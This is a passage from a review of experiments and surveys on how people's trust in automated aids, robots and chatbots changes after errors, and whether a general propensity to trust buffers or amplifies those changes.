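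Each participant made a first choice, received a suggestion from the aid, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. Because there were only two pictures to choose from, the participant could also tell whether the aid had been right. The participant then marked their trust on a line, and the researchers converted the mark to a score from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not how often it erred.

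The table shows how much trust changed on average after each combination of events. It leaves out two combinations that almost never occurred, in which a participant's final choice differed from both the aid's advice and their own first choice, and was either right or wrong.

| First choice | Aid's suggestion | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
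| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |

In two comparisons by Yang and colleagues where only the aid's suggestion differed, an error reduced trust 2.6 and 3.1 times as much as a correct suggestion raised it. The formula gives a threefold difference for someone who expects the aid to be right 75% of the time, which was realistic here. So, as with Yu and colleagues' warning light, the result need not mean that people are especially sensitive to errors.

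Trust also depended on the outcome of the aid's mistake. When participants had first chosen correctly, a wrong suggestion lowered their trust by 5.0 points if they followed it and by 3.7 if they ignored it. Participants also seemed to lose more trust when the aid was wrong and they had first been right (5.0 points) than when it made the same mistake as they had (4.2), but this difference was only marginally significant.

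Before the task, participants answered Merritt's six questions about trusting machines. The researchers included these scores in their analysis of the changes in trust and tested for interactions, which makes this one of the more direct tests of moderation. They found neither a main effect of propensity nor an interaction, so there was no sign that propensity buffered or amplified the changes in trust.

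Propensity did predict trust at the end. At the same level of reliability, someone who scored 10 points higher on propensity gave the aid 4.5 more points of trust after the last decision. The simplest explanation is that trusting people started higher and stayed higher because errors affected everyone about equally. *Changes in Trust in Automation (TIA) after performing a visual search task* reports a similar pattern over a whole session. Participants searched for objects with and without an automated system, and their trust in it fell. People with higher machine trust propensity had more trust on average, but propensity made no more difference after the task than before it.

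The result doesn't rule out moderation, however. Changes in trust after errors varied widely between people, with standard deviations of 4.2 to 4.6 points, and each of the three kinds of error had data from only 63 to 68 people. If each standard deviation of propensity added 1 point to the drop, someone one standard deviation above average would lose about 5 points after an error, and someone one standard deviation below average would lose about 3. The experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a difference of that size.

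Small differences can also add up over many decisions. A difference of one standard deviation in propensity corresponded to a difference of about 6 points in trust at the end of the task. Participants could change their rating 39 times after the first one, so an average difference of 0.15 points each time would produce the whole gap. The researchers could not have detected an effect that small on any single change.

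How people act on the aid's advice could produce amplification even if propensity has no effect on their reactions. Suppose that, when their own first choice was right, a trusting person follows 80% of the aid's wrong suggestions and a wary person follows 40%. With the averages in the table, the trusting person loses 4.7 points per error and the wary one 4.2. Both react identically to the same events, but the aid misleads the trusting person more often. This analysis leaves out that difference because it compares people only after the same combination of choices.

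Averages can also hide differences in how people's trust develops. Chung and Yang (2024) addressed this in *Associations Between Trust Dynamics and Personal Characteristics* by grouping people by how their trust changed over time. Research of this kind distinguishes three groups: "Bayesian decision makers", who adjust their trust much as the formula describes; "oscillators", whose trust fluctuates dramatically; and "disbelievers", whose trust is extremely low.

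Disbelievers have little trust to lose, so if wary people are more often disbelievers, their trust will drop only slightly after errors. The larger drops among trusting people would then look like amplification. If trusting people are more often oscillators, they will lose more trust after errors and gain more after successes, as in Pop and colleagues' experiment. These links are conjectures. Earlier research on personality and propensity to trust mostly concerned trust at a single moment, and the earlier groupings came mostly from experiments with automation that was right more than 70% of the time. A much less accurate aid might turn some Bayesian decision makers into disbelievers, and their distrust would be justified.

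### Who keeps using the aid

Patton and Wickens found in their review that trust ratings are only loosely related to dependence, so someone whose trust drops more may still keep using the aid. Two experiments measured propensity to trust, trust in a particular system and use of that system in the same people.

In Hass's doctoral thesis, *Can I get a second opinion?* (2019), personality and other user characteristics predicted attitudes towards automation but not how often people used it. In the main experiment, 244 students judged whether each of 100 photographs of skin showed cancer. For each photograph, they could decide themselves or let an automated aid decide. The aid was right 60% of the time, about as often as untrained people in an earlier test of the same images.

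Hass measured general trust in automation with a few questions about uses such as computer-aided surgery. Participants rated their trust in this aid after five practice images and again at the end. The average rating fell from 21.9 to 18.0 on a scale from 6 to 30. The table gives the correlations between the measures.

| | Initial trust | Final trust | Use of the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trust in automation | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
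| Initial trust | | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Final trust | 0.35 | | 0.62 |

General trust was significantly related to initial trust but not to final trust, much as in Merritt and Ilgen's experiment. But the two correlations differ by only 0.08, which could easily arise by chance, so this experiment is weak evidence that the influence of general trust faded.

People's general trust in automation beforehand predicted how often they used the aid, but very weakly. The correlation was 0.16, which means that trust accounted for about 3% of the variation in use. Trust in people in general didn't predict use at all.

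The much higher correlation between use and final trust, 0.62, is hard to interpret. Students may have used the aid because they had come to trust it, or reported trust that matched what they had just done. They had also seen different amounts of evidence about the aid's accuracy. After each image, everyone learned whether it showed cancer, but only those who had let the aid decide saw its answer. A student who used it for 60 images would have seen about 24 errors, while one who used it for 10 would have seen about four.

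This makes the design unsuitable for comparing how trusting and wary people react to errors. If trusting people use the aid more, they see more of its mistakes, and might lose more trust even if each mistake affects them no more than anyone else. Showing every participant the aid's answer for every image would remove this problem, but the experiment would then be less like ordinary use, where people who use an aid more see more of its mistakes.

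Most students were reluctant to use the aid. On average they let it decide on just over a third of the images. Hass calculated that using it on 56% would have been sensible, because untrained people had been right less than 60% of the time on 56 of the 100 images. But the students may have known when they needed help, since they were right on 67% of the images they chose to judge without it.

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) asked 17 US Army aviators, with an average of almost 2,200 flight hours, to do four simulated aviation tasks at once: monitor systems, handle communications, track a target and manage resources. The aviators could hand any task over to automation at any time, and prompts suggested doing so when their performance fell too low.

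Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes. The automation was 70% reliable in two of them and 90% reliable in the other two. Before the trials, the aviators filled in a questionnaire about their propensity to trust automation, and after each trial they filled in the Trust between People and Automation scale.

Aviators with a higher propensity to trust reported more trust in the automation. Each additional point on the propensity questionnaire was associated with 1.38 more points on the trust scale, but the estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval about 0 to 2.7). Neither propensity nor trust in the automation predicted how long the aviators left it on, how often they switched it on themselves or how often they followed a prompt.

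With 17 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. Correlations as small as those in Hass's experiment would almost certainly have gone undetected here. The aviators' results therefore don't rule out an effect of trust on use, though they make a very strong relationship less likely.

The aviators also used the automation about equally often whether it was 70 or 90% reliable. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both levels good enough when they had so much else to do. The difference may also have been hard to notice, because the experimenters lowered reliability by changing how quickly the automation responded and how closely it had to keep to its targets, which is less conspicuous than a detector missing a gun. The analysis did not test whether more trusting aviators reduced their use more when the automation got worse, so it provides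 little evidence for or against such an effect.

The demands of the work predicted use better. Aviators handed over tracking and resource management, which need constant adjustment, to the automation more often than communications or system monitoring. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was high. Leaving the automation on improved their scores but didn't make the work feel easier, perhaps because they kept watching it. An aviator who loses trust in automation after an error may therefore soon switch it back on because he has other tasks to do, but check it more carefully.

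## Experiments built around one failure or broken promise

In experiments with a planned failure, researchers can directly measure how much trust drops, but they have rarely tested whether the drop depends on trust propensity, a person's general tendency to trust. The most direct test found that trust dropped less in people with higher trust propensity, though the failure was a broken promise about money.

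### A partner that kept back money

Gibson and colleagues had 49 students play a lending game. Each student played a banker with $50 in a virtual account and kept whatever was in it at the end. In each of six rounds, the student lent money to a "runner", who tried to increase it by collecting boxes in a virtual maze. Before each round, the runner promised to return the loan plus half of the earnings. The student then chose a small, medium or large loan (between $1 and $13), watched the runner for two minutes and learned how much money had come back.

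For some students the runner was a person secretly working with the experimenters, and for others it was Nao, a small humanoid robot. The experimenters described the robot as "self-preserving" to make a broken promise believable. Both runners' performance was in fact the same recording. The runner returned the promised amount in the first three rounds, too little in rounds 4 and 5, and the promised amount again in round 6. In every round, students rated their trust using 11 statements from the Trust between People and Automation scale, with "the runner" in place of "the system".

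Gibson and colleagues analysed the ratings with a discontinuous growth model, which describes trust as a steady trend that a sudden event interrupts:

trust = b0 + b1T + b2D + b3R.

T counts the rounds until the first broken promise and then stops, so b1 is the earlier trend. D changes from 0 to 1 at the first broken promise, so b2 is the sudden drop. R changes from 0 to 1 a round later, so b3 is what happens next. The estimates were b0 = 4.91, b1 = 0.27, b2 = −1.06 and b3 = −0.40, which gives these averages:

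| Round | Runner's behaviour | T | D | R | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kept the promise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.91 |
| 2 | Kept the promise | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.18 |
| 3 | Kept the promise | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5.45 |
| 4 | Returned too little | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4.39 |
| 5 | Returned too little | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3.99 |

b3 is usually called "recovery", but here trust fell further because the runner underpaid again. Round 6 is missing because the researchers couldn't get stable estimates from a model with a second turning point. The drop of 1.06 is measured from the level in round 3, and it becomes 1.33 when measured from where the upward trend was heading.

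The model also estimates a separate starting level, trend and drop for each student, so the researchers could test which characteristics went with a larger or smaller drop. They measured interpersonal trust propensity with the questionnaire about salespeople, experts and strangers that Mayer and Davis used in 1999. The interaction between propensity and the drop was +0.54, meaning the drop was about half a point smaller for each extra unit of propensity. The next table applies the estimates to people one unit above and below the average.

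| | Wary person | Average person | Trusting person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 4.67 | 4.91 | 5.15 |
| Round 3 | 4.95 | 5.45 | 5.95 |
| Round 4 | 3.35 | 4.39 | 5.43 |
| Drop | 1.60 | 1.06 | 0.52 |

This is buffering whether we measure the drop in trust in points or as a proportion. The wary person loses almost a third of her trust, and the trusting person loses about a tenth. The data clearly support only this difference in the drops, because the differences between them in round 1 trust and in how fast their trust grew are not statistically significant.

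### How much weight the lending game can bear

Even that support is weak. The interaction estimate of 0.54 has a standard error of 0.26, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 1.05. The true buffering effect could be negligible or about twice the estimate. If the true value were 0.54, repeating the experiment with another 49 students would have only about a 50% chance of finding a significant result.

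Gibson and colleagues also tested seven other predictors: the type of partner, age, gender, two measures of trust in people, distrust and suspicion. They tested whether each one predicted the starting level of trust, the trend and the drop, then repeated all 21 tests with students' suspicion of the runner as the outcome. Four of the 42 tests were significant, and chance alone would produce about two. In the published tables, all four had t-values between 2.07 and 2.09, just above the threshold of about 2. If none of the seven predictors affected the trust drop, and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 30% chance that at least one would look significant.

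The other measure of trust in people, a personality scale with items such as "Trust others", had a null result, with an interaction of −0.01 with the drop in trust, although it was more internally consistent than the propensity questionnaire (alpha of 0.83 compared with 0.68). The model included both scales, so each estimate compares people with the same score on the other scale, which can hide an effect the two share. Still, if a general readiness to trust people protects trust after a broken promise, it's odd that only one of the two questionnaires about it shows any sign of this.

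Gibson and colleagues had suggested that questions about particular groups, such as salespeople, might predict trust in a particular partner better than very general ones. That is plausible for a lending game, but it is also a reason not to expect the result to carry over to a chatbot that invents a source, since someone's opinion of salespeople has little to do with software. The researchers had also dropped two of the questionnaire's eight items because they lowered its consistency. One was about having to stay alert in case somebody takes advantage of you, which is close to what the runner did.

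The data on suspicion support the result only weakly. Suspicion rose by 1.04 after the first underpayment. It rose less among people with higher propensity (−0.30 per unit), but this difference was not significant.

The experiment did not measure people's propensity to trust machines. Trust fell by similar amounts with the human and the robot, so the researchers dropped partner type from the model. They report no test of whether trust propensity had the same effect with both partners. The buffering effect could have come mainly from students who thought they were lending to a person.

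The failure also differed from most machine failures, because the runner collected its boxes as usual and then kept money it had promised to return. If betrayal made trusting people react more strongly, this experiment would be a good place to see it, but the estimate is in the opposite direction. Three rounds with a stranger may be too few for anyone to feel betrayed. Bankers also couldn't see how much money the runner had, so a trusting student could suppose that the round had gone badly.

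Merritt and Ilgen, and Pop and colleagues, found that trusting people reacted more strongly to poor performance, but they measured people's expectations of machines and used aids that made repeated errors. Their findings conflict with Gibson and colleagues' only if propensity to trust people and propensity to trust machines have the same effect, and if a broken promise is equivalent to an aid missing a weapon. Gibson and colleagues also tested buffering only for the first underpayment. They didn't test whether propensity affected the further fall in round 5, because they found that this fall didn't vary significantly between students.

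### The same explosion as an error or a choice

*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to distinguish malfunctions from broken promises. In its experiment, 44 students followed a virtual guide through two simulated military missions. The guide, a soldier for half the students and a four-legged robot for the others, was supposed to steer them around explosives. In each mission it succeeded once before an explosive went off a few metres ahead.

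Shortly afterwards, the guide gave one of two explanations. In one mission, it said its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Students rated the guide's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 before the explosion, after it, and after the explanation.

| | Before | After the explosion | After "weak sensor" or "quickest route" |
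|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability, choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence, error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence, choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity, error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity, choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The explosion mainly lowered ratings of the guide's ability. Ratings of benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels after the guide blamed its sensor. After it admitted taking a risk, benevolence ratings fell further and integrity ratings barely changed. The students had seen the same kind of event both times, so the difference came from what they thought had caused it. Kox and colleagues found this pattern whether the guide was a soldier or a robot. In answers to open questions, some students treated the sensor as separate from the guide, even when the guide was a robot, which may be one reason the weak sensor did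 so little lasting harm.

Kox and colleagues describe no measure of trust propensity, so their results can't show whether trusting people prefer the kinder explanation. But their experiment shows why the buffering Gibson and colleagues describe may not extend to malfunctions. Believing that people are generally honest gives someone a reason to doubt that a partner meant to cheat, but not to doubt that a sensor is weak.

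### One wrong image in fourteen

The experiment by Freel and colleagues is much larger and involves an ordinary error. Its 364 participants each judged 14 images with the help of an AI classifier. Some imagined they were military operators looking for threats, and others imagined they were moderating social media for children. For each image, participants said whether they agreed with the classifier, then saw the correct answer. The classifier made either no mistakes or one false alarm, labelling something harmless as dangerous. The false alarm came first, last or at a random point.

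To choose the severe and minor mistakes, the researchers had asked 117 other people to rate candidate images. After the task, participants rated their trust once, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | No mistake | Mistake on the first image | At a random point | On the last image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 3.40 | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 |
| Minor | 3.26 | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 |

A severe mistake on the last image lowered trust by 0.68 compared with the matching group that saw no mistake. A minor mistake had almost no effect on trust, wherever it appeared. One participant wrote that the device only made one mistake, "but it was a really big one".

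Average trust in the two groups that saw no mistake differed by 0.14, probably by chance, since the labels "severe" and "minor" meant nothing for them. Compared with the average of both groups, 3.33, trust was 0.61 points lower when a severe mistake came last and 0.35 points lower when it came first. So trust was higher when 13 correct answers followed the mistake, as Lee and See's account of fading would predict. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups without a mistake, severity and timing each still had a significant effect, but the evidence that they reinforced each other was weaker (p = 0.08).

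Freel and colleagues conclude that late, severe mistakes hurt trust in the military setting but not significantly on social media. Trust was 0.85 lower in the military setting and 0.55 lower on social media than in the matching groups that saw no mistake. But a significant drop in one setting and not the other doesn't show that the settings differ. A direct test found no sign that the combined effect of severity and timing depended on the setting (p = 0.58). The correction for multiple comparisons was also very strict, and appears to cover all 120 possible pairs of the 16 groups. Without it, the social media drop would have a p-value of about 0.003.

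The experiment would have been a good opportunity to test moderation by trust propensity. Freel and colleagues write that propensity can shape how people interpret errors, and that they measured it, along with experience and expertise, "to account for these individual-level factors". Their appendix and statistical tables show that propensity played no part in the reported result.

The questionnaire in the appendix is McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar's 12-item set about people. Its items cover whether most folks keep their promises and whether professionals do their jobs well, but none is about machines or AI. In the appendix's outline of the survey, it comes near the end, after the ratings of trust in the classifier and questions about confidence, workload and expertise. If the survey followed that order, everyone answered the questionnaire after seeing the mistake. Measuring a moderator that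 late can distort a test of moderation, though one mislabelled picture probably affects people's opinion of other people less than their opinion of AI.

The degrees of freedom confirm that the reported analysis included propensity as neither a moderator nor a covariate. With 364 participants and 16 group averages to estimate, 348 degrees of freedom are left, as the table reports. A covariate would have left 347 or fewer. The researchers describe their additional measures as "descriptive factors".

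The data could still be used to test whether propensity to trust changes the effect of a severe mistake. If the groups were about equal in size, comparing everyone who saw a severe mistake with everyone who saw none would have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of about 0.23 points per standard deviation of propensity. The average drop in that comparison is 0.41 points, so the test could detect strong buffering or amplification but would often miss a mild effect.

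Participants' comments suggest that people react differently to a single early mistake. Two people saw the classifier get only the first image wrong. One, on the social media task, came to see it as a "surprisingly really good AI tool". The other wrote that the later correct answers didn't "mean anything" because it could still make substantial mistakes. These two people might differ in their propensity to trust, but also in the setting they imagined or the severity of the mistake they saw.

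### Biased hiring recommendations

In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Langer, König and colleagues (2022) measured participants' propensity to trust both people and technology. Participants imagined working in personnel selection at an insurance company. In each of 12 rounds, a human colleague or an automated system sent them a shortlist of applicants, and they rated their trust and decided whether to accept the list. In rounds 5 to 8, most of the shortlisted applicants were men, although the company wanted diversity and the applicant pool was balanced. Before round 9, participants received an apology for the imbalance and were told that the problem had been solved.

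The 121 participants in the main analysis, nearly all psychology students, trusted the human more at first. The biased lists then lowered trust in the human more than trust in the system. But acceptance of the lists fell about equally for both, from around 70% to below 30%. Here too, the same failure affected trust ratings and decisions to rely on advice differently.

Trust in the human started higher, but that can't fully explain why it fell further. Participants initially rated the system's integrity above the human's, yet the system's integrity rating fell less. Langer and colleagues suggest that people expect machines to be consistent and unbiased, or see less intention to discriminate behind what a machine does. A high expectation of the system's integrity went with a smaller drop, as assimilation would predict. However, this compares two kinds of adviser rather than trusting and wary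 people.

Some participants had read at the start that their adviser usually did good work but could make errors. Langer and colleagues expected this warning to reduce the loss of trust when the system proved biased, but trust in the system fell further among people who had read it. Unlike the briefing in Kraus et al.'s simulated car, a warning that only says errors are possible doesn't give people a harmless explanation for them.

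The effect of the warning also depends on who is excluded from the analysis. Langer and colleagues excluded 77 people who misremembered the warning, the kind of adviser or the biased rounds. When they included these people, most of the results that depended on the warning were no longer significant. Such exclusions can also unbalance the randomly assigned groups.

Propensity to trust appears only in a footnote to the results, where Langer and colleagues write that including it did not change the results enough to alter their interpretation. This suggests that they used it as a covariate. They report no interaction between propensity and the fall in trust. Participants filled in the propensity questionnaires at the end, after four rounds of biased lists and an apology.

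### Chatbots that lose money or invent restaurants

*Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (2026) measured trust much more often than Freel and colleagues did. In this experiment, 132 students in Shanghai invested virtual coins in digital art on the advice of a chatbot called Tobi. Tobi's messages actually came from a research assistant in a nearby room. In each of seven rounds, students had 100 coins and decided how many to invest. The investments lost money in rounds 4 and 6 and succeeded in the others. After seeing each result, students rated their trust from 0 to 10.

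Average trust rose from 7.40 to 8.23 over the first three rounds and fell to 6.18 after the first loss. It rose to 7.34 after a success, then fell to 5.53 after the second loss. Investments changed much less. After the first loss, students cut their average investment by 7%, from 76 coins to 71, although their trust ratings had fallen by a quarter. After the second loss they invested more than before, probably because it was the last round and they decided to risk everything.

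The chatbot Tobi spoke to some students as a friend and to others as a servant who called them "master". Trust in the servile version fell by 2.58 points after the loss, and trust in the friendly one by 1.53. The researchers had expected the loss to hurt more when it came from a friend, much as "love becomes hate" predicts for loyal customers. They suggest that people expect a servant to be competent above all, and find it easier to forgive a friend.

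The experiment also measured general trust in technology and used it as a covariate, together with sex, age, field of study and appetite for risk. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* doesn't report how well general trust predicted the drop or whether it interacted with Tobi's social role. Since everyone experienced the same losses, the researchers could have related students' general trust to the size of the drop to find out whether more trusting students lost more or less trust. With 132 students, this analysis would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.5 points per standard deviation of general trust, a quarter of the average drop. That makes it a more sensitive test of moderation than most experiments here allow.

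The questionnaire would complicate such a test. All three items were about giving technology the benefit of the doubt, and two mentioned trusting it until there is a reason not to. Students also appear to have answered them after the game, when Tobi had already given them two reasons not to trust it, so any buffering could result from the late measurement.

A lost investment is also an ambiguous failure, because good advice can lose money and a student could blame the market instead of Tobi. Invented facts are harder to excuse. In *AI Hallucinations in Tourism*, Rejón-Guardia, Molinillo and Anaya-Sánchez (2026) tested how people respond to them. They showed 1,004 students at a Spanish university ChatGPT screenshots of a plan for a trip to Barcelona. About half also learned that one restaurant in the plan did not exist, two sights were not close together and the suggested route was a bad idea.

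These students rated ChatGPT's accuracy at 3.93 out of 7, compared with 4.53 in the group that saw no errors. The errors had no significant direct effect on students' intention to follow the plan, but they had a negative indirect effect, because students who saw them trusted ChatGPT less, and lower trust went with less willingness to follow its advice.

In a second experiment, with 241 students, Rejón-Guardia and colleagues added a short message about how the trip had turned out. Average willingness to follow the plan was 4.94 after a good outcome and 3.33 after a bad one. They also report a significant interaction between the outcome and how noticeable the error was, but its p-value was 0.183. The experiment therefore provides clear evidence that people dislike advice that turns out badly, but much weaker evidence that an invented restaurant matters more to them after a bad outcome.

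Neither experiment measured students' trust in ChatGPT before the errors appeared, and the methods describe no measure of trust propensity. Most of the students already used ChatGPT regularly, so many must have had firm opinions of it. A short questionnaire beforehand would have made the larger experiment quite informative. With 1,004 people, it could have detected an interaction between trust and the errors of about 0.24 points in perceived accuracy, compared with an average error effect of 0.60 points.

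### Repairing trust after a failure

Propensity to trust could also affect how far trust recovers once a partner apologises or explains. Esterwood and Robert tested a similar idea in their 2022 experiment *Having the Right Attitude*. They had 100 people work with a robot that made three mistakes and responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises, depending on the group. People's attitudes towards robots affected how well these responses restored trust. Attitude mattered most after the second mistake, and it changed the effect of promises more than that of the other responses.

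That does test whether an existing attitude moderates people's responses, but liking robots is not the same as being ready to trust them. The moderation also concerned trust repair rather than the initial drop, and someone who loses a lot of trust after a mistake can still be easy to win back.

In *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, a master's thesis from Delft (Guo, 2026), participants built block structures with guidance from a human or a humanoid robot. After a round without problems, the partner made a mistake, and it later apologised, explained the mistake and promised to do better. Participants trusted the robot less than the human at first, but their trust fell more sharply after the human's mistake. Trust in the robot then returned to its starting level, and trust in the human nearly did.

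This matches Langer and colleagues' finding that people lost more trust in the human adviser, while Gibson and colleagues and Kox and colleagues found no clear difference between human and robot partners. The perfect automation schema would predict a steeper fall in trust for machines, but none of the four studies found one. Guo lists no questionnaire on propensity to trust among the measures, so the thesis can't show whether people who expect more of machines were an exception.

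Experiments that ask about trust only at the end can also mistake faster recovery for a weaker reaction to the failure. Suppose a trusting person and a wary person both rate a robot 6 out of 7, and both drop to 3 when it makes a mistake. The robot apologises, and the trusting person goes back up to 5 while the wary person stays at 3. A researcher who compared only their first and last ratings would find drops of 1 and 3 and report strong buffering, although the mistake itself had affected them equally. In Freel and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw the mistake on the first image had 13 correct answers to help them recover before they were asked about their trust. If propensity to trust speeds up recovery, it would affect their ratings more than those of people who saw the mistake last.

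## What users of real chatbots report after errors

Surveys and field studies of real chatbot users cover things that experiments with planted errors mostly leave out, such as months of earlier use and work that matters to the person. But researchers rarely know how much someone in these studies trusted the chatbot just before an error, so they can't calculate how far that person's trust fell.

### Half report no loss of trust

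*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports an online survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, which are false but plausible statements by a language model. The survey ran from December 2024 to January 2025 and used ChatGPT as its example. Five people had never used a language model and skipped most of the questions. The other 187 could answer four multiple-choice and eleven open questions, including whether they had noticed hallucinations and whether this had affected their trust. One researcher sorted the written answers into categories, and another checked the sorting.

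Of the participants, 49% reported no change in trust, 20% a small fall and 31% a large one. Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations did not cause a general loss of trust and that people instead adjusted how they used the chatbot. That is a generous reading, since about half the participants said they trusted it less.

The 49% whose trust was unchanged may also include many people who had never noticed a hallucination. Only 68% of participants said they had experienced one, while 18% said they hadn't and 14% weren't sure. If all these percentages describe the same 187 people, up to two thirds of the unchanged group may never have noticed one.

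Trust that stays unchanged after an error can also be high or low. One participant usually got very good answers and put their trust at 90–95%. Another had been very sceptical from the beginning. If both reported no change, they would fall into the same survey category, even though the first trusted the chatbot and forgave it while the second had little trust to lose.

Participants' explanations fit several theories of why trust falls. Some had expected too much, including one who recalled believing "almost naively" that ChatGPT would probably answer every question correctly. Others cited experience, saying that a long run of good answers had kept their trust high or that repeated errors had gradually made them more critical. Trust also depended on the stakes, and 11% said they consciously adjusted it to the situation. One participant reported complete trust when a mistake would do no harm,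 but only 70–80% when the answer had to be right. To answer a single question about trust, such a person has to average over very different uses.

The survey itself caused some of the reported loss of trust, because it showed participants an example of a hallucination. Two participants who reported a large loss had not known that hallucinations existed and probably lost trust when they saw the example. One of them wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust."

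Ryser and colleagues describe no measure of trust propensity, so their results can't show whether generally trusting people lost more or less trust than others. The participants' comments can't show this either, because the participant with naive expectations might trust all technology, or might have trusted only ChatGPT after a few impressive answers.

Becoming more wary doesn't always change how people use a chatbot. One participant had become a bit suspicious of ChatGPT but used it no less. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, found something similar in a two-week study of 45 people who used chatbots for at least an hour a day. Participants installed a browser extension in which a second AI model checked each answer for problems such as invented facts and flattery. The extension hid its warnings in the first week and showed them in the second. Nearly all participants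 said they had become more aware of AI's potential harms, but this did not necessarily change how they used the chatbots in a visible way. One participant did say they had stopped putting so much emotion into prompts after noticing how many answers were flattering.

### Propensity and trust in ChatGPT

Two Swiss surveys measured trust propensity, but their questions were about ChatGPT in general and not about any failure. Karg, Ritz and Asprion (2025), in *Propensity Matters*, surveyed 105 people, all but one of them students. Karg, Jäger and Asprion (2026), in *Trust in AI Revisited*, gave the same questions to 97 employees of a large bank.

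Both surveys measured three parts of perceived trustworthiness. Performance is how competent and reliable ChatGPT seems, process is how understandable and predictable it seems, and purpose is whether its developers seem to mean well. The researchers used path analysis, which estimates several connected regressions together. The coefficients in the table are standardised, so 0.5 means a difference of one standard deviation in the first variable goes with a difference of half a standard deviation in the second, if the other variables that lead to the second are equal.

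| Path | Students | Bank employees |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity → performance | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Propensity → process | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Propensity → purpose | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Propensity → trust | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Performance → trust | 0.38 | 0.22 (not significant) |
| Process → trust | 0.13 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Purpose → trust | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Trust → intended use | 0.33 | 0.40 |

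Propensity is linked to trust both directly and through the three perceptions. Multiplying the coefficients along each route and adding the results gives the total link:

- students: 0.26 + 0.55 × 0.38 + 0.38 × 0.13 + 0.25 × 0.21 ≈ 0.57
- bank employees: 0.34 + 0.56 × 0.22 + 0.33 × 0.01 + 0.35 × 0.30 ≈ 0.57

The totals are almost identical. Multiplying again by the path from trust to intended use gives about 0.19 for the students and 0.23 for the bank employees. Trusting people therefore trust ChatGPT considerably more than wary people do, but intend to use it only a little more.

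Performance was the strongest predictor of trust among the students but was not significant among the bank employees. Karg and colleagues suggest that the employees, who didn't use ChatGPT at work, had less experience of its performance and so relied more on their general disposition. This would fit Lee and See's claim that propensity matters most early on. But the path from performance to trust may not differ between the two groups. The 95% confidence interval for the bank employees runs from −0.03 to 0.48, which includes the students' estimate of 0.38, and the difference of 0.15 between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.16. The direct path from propensity to trust was stronger at the bank, but not by enough to show that disposition mattered more there.

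The replication provides better evidence for the paths from propensity to the three perceptions. The original model lacked these paths and fitted the students' answers badly, so the researchers added them after looking at the data. Paths added this way can reflect chance patterns in one sample, but all three were significant again among the bank employees. The model as a whole still fitted the employees' answers imperfectly.

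People with a higher propensity to trust tend to rate ChatGPT's performance higher, perhaps because they excuse its errors, as buffering would predict. They may also notice fewer errors or use ChatGPT for easier tasks. Since participants answered all the questions in one sitting, some may simply have given high ratings to everything. The surveys show that trusting people trust ChatGPT more, but not how their trust changes when it gets something wrong, so the results are compatible with amplification as well as buffering.

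### Searching for problems and trusting more

People can see a chatbot make a mistake and still trust it more by the end of the session. For *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to check whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair answers. Participants had 551 conversations with it, mostly about topics from their everyday use, and flagged any problems. They often didn't find the problems they expected. On average, they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found any problems.

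The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, an account of the study, adds that many people treated the session as a personal audit and took a lack of obvious faults as proof of reliability. They tended to look for glaring problems, such as political favouritism or instructions for illegal acts, and could miss subtler bias. A professional tone, quick answers and citations also reassured them.

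Ordinary learning could produce the same result. Suppose a wary user expects 60% of the answers to be acceptable and a trusting user expects 90%, and each holds that expectation as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers. Both then see nine good answers and one bad one. By the formula from the worked example, the wary user's expectation rises to (6 + 9)/20, or 75%, while the trusting user's stays at (9 + 9)/20, or 90%. The bad answer lowered both expectations when it appeared, but the good answers offset the drop for the trusting user and more than offset it for the wary one. Ratings taken only before and after the session can't separate the effect of the bad answer from that of the good ones.

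People who rated the chatbot as more trustworthy at the start were less likely to flag problems. They may have asked it easier questions, searched less thoroughly or judged its answers more kindly. Trust ratings rose quickly, even among people who were sceptical at first. Regression to the mean would raise some of the sceptics' ratings anyway, but it can't explain why the whole group's average rose. Tolsdorf and colleagues suggest that people treated the chatbot's answers as deliberate and reasoned, and judged it largely by how useful it seemed.

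These differences concern initial trust in one chatbot, not trust propensity. They also don't show whether sceptical or trusting people lost more trust immediately after finding a problem. Comparing only the people who flagged something would be unfair, because the trusting people among them may be more critical than other trusting people.

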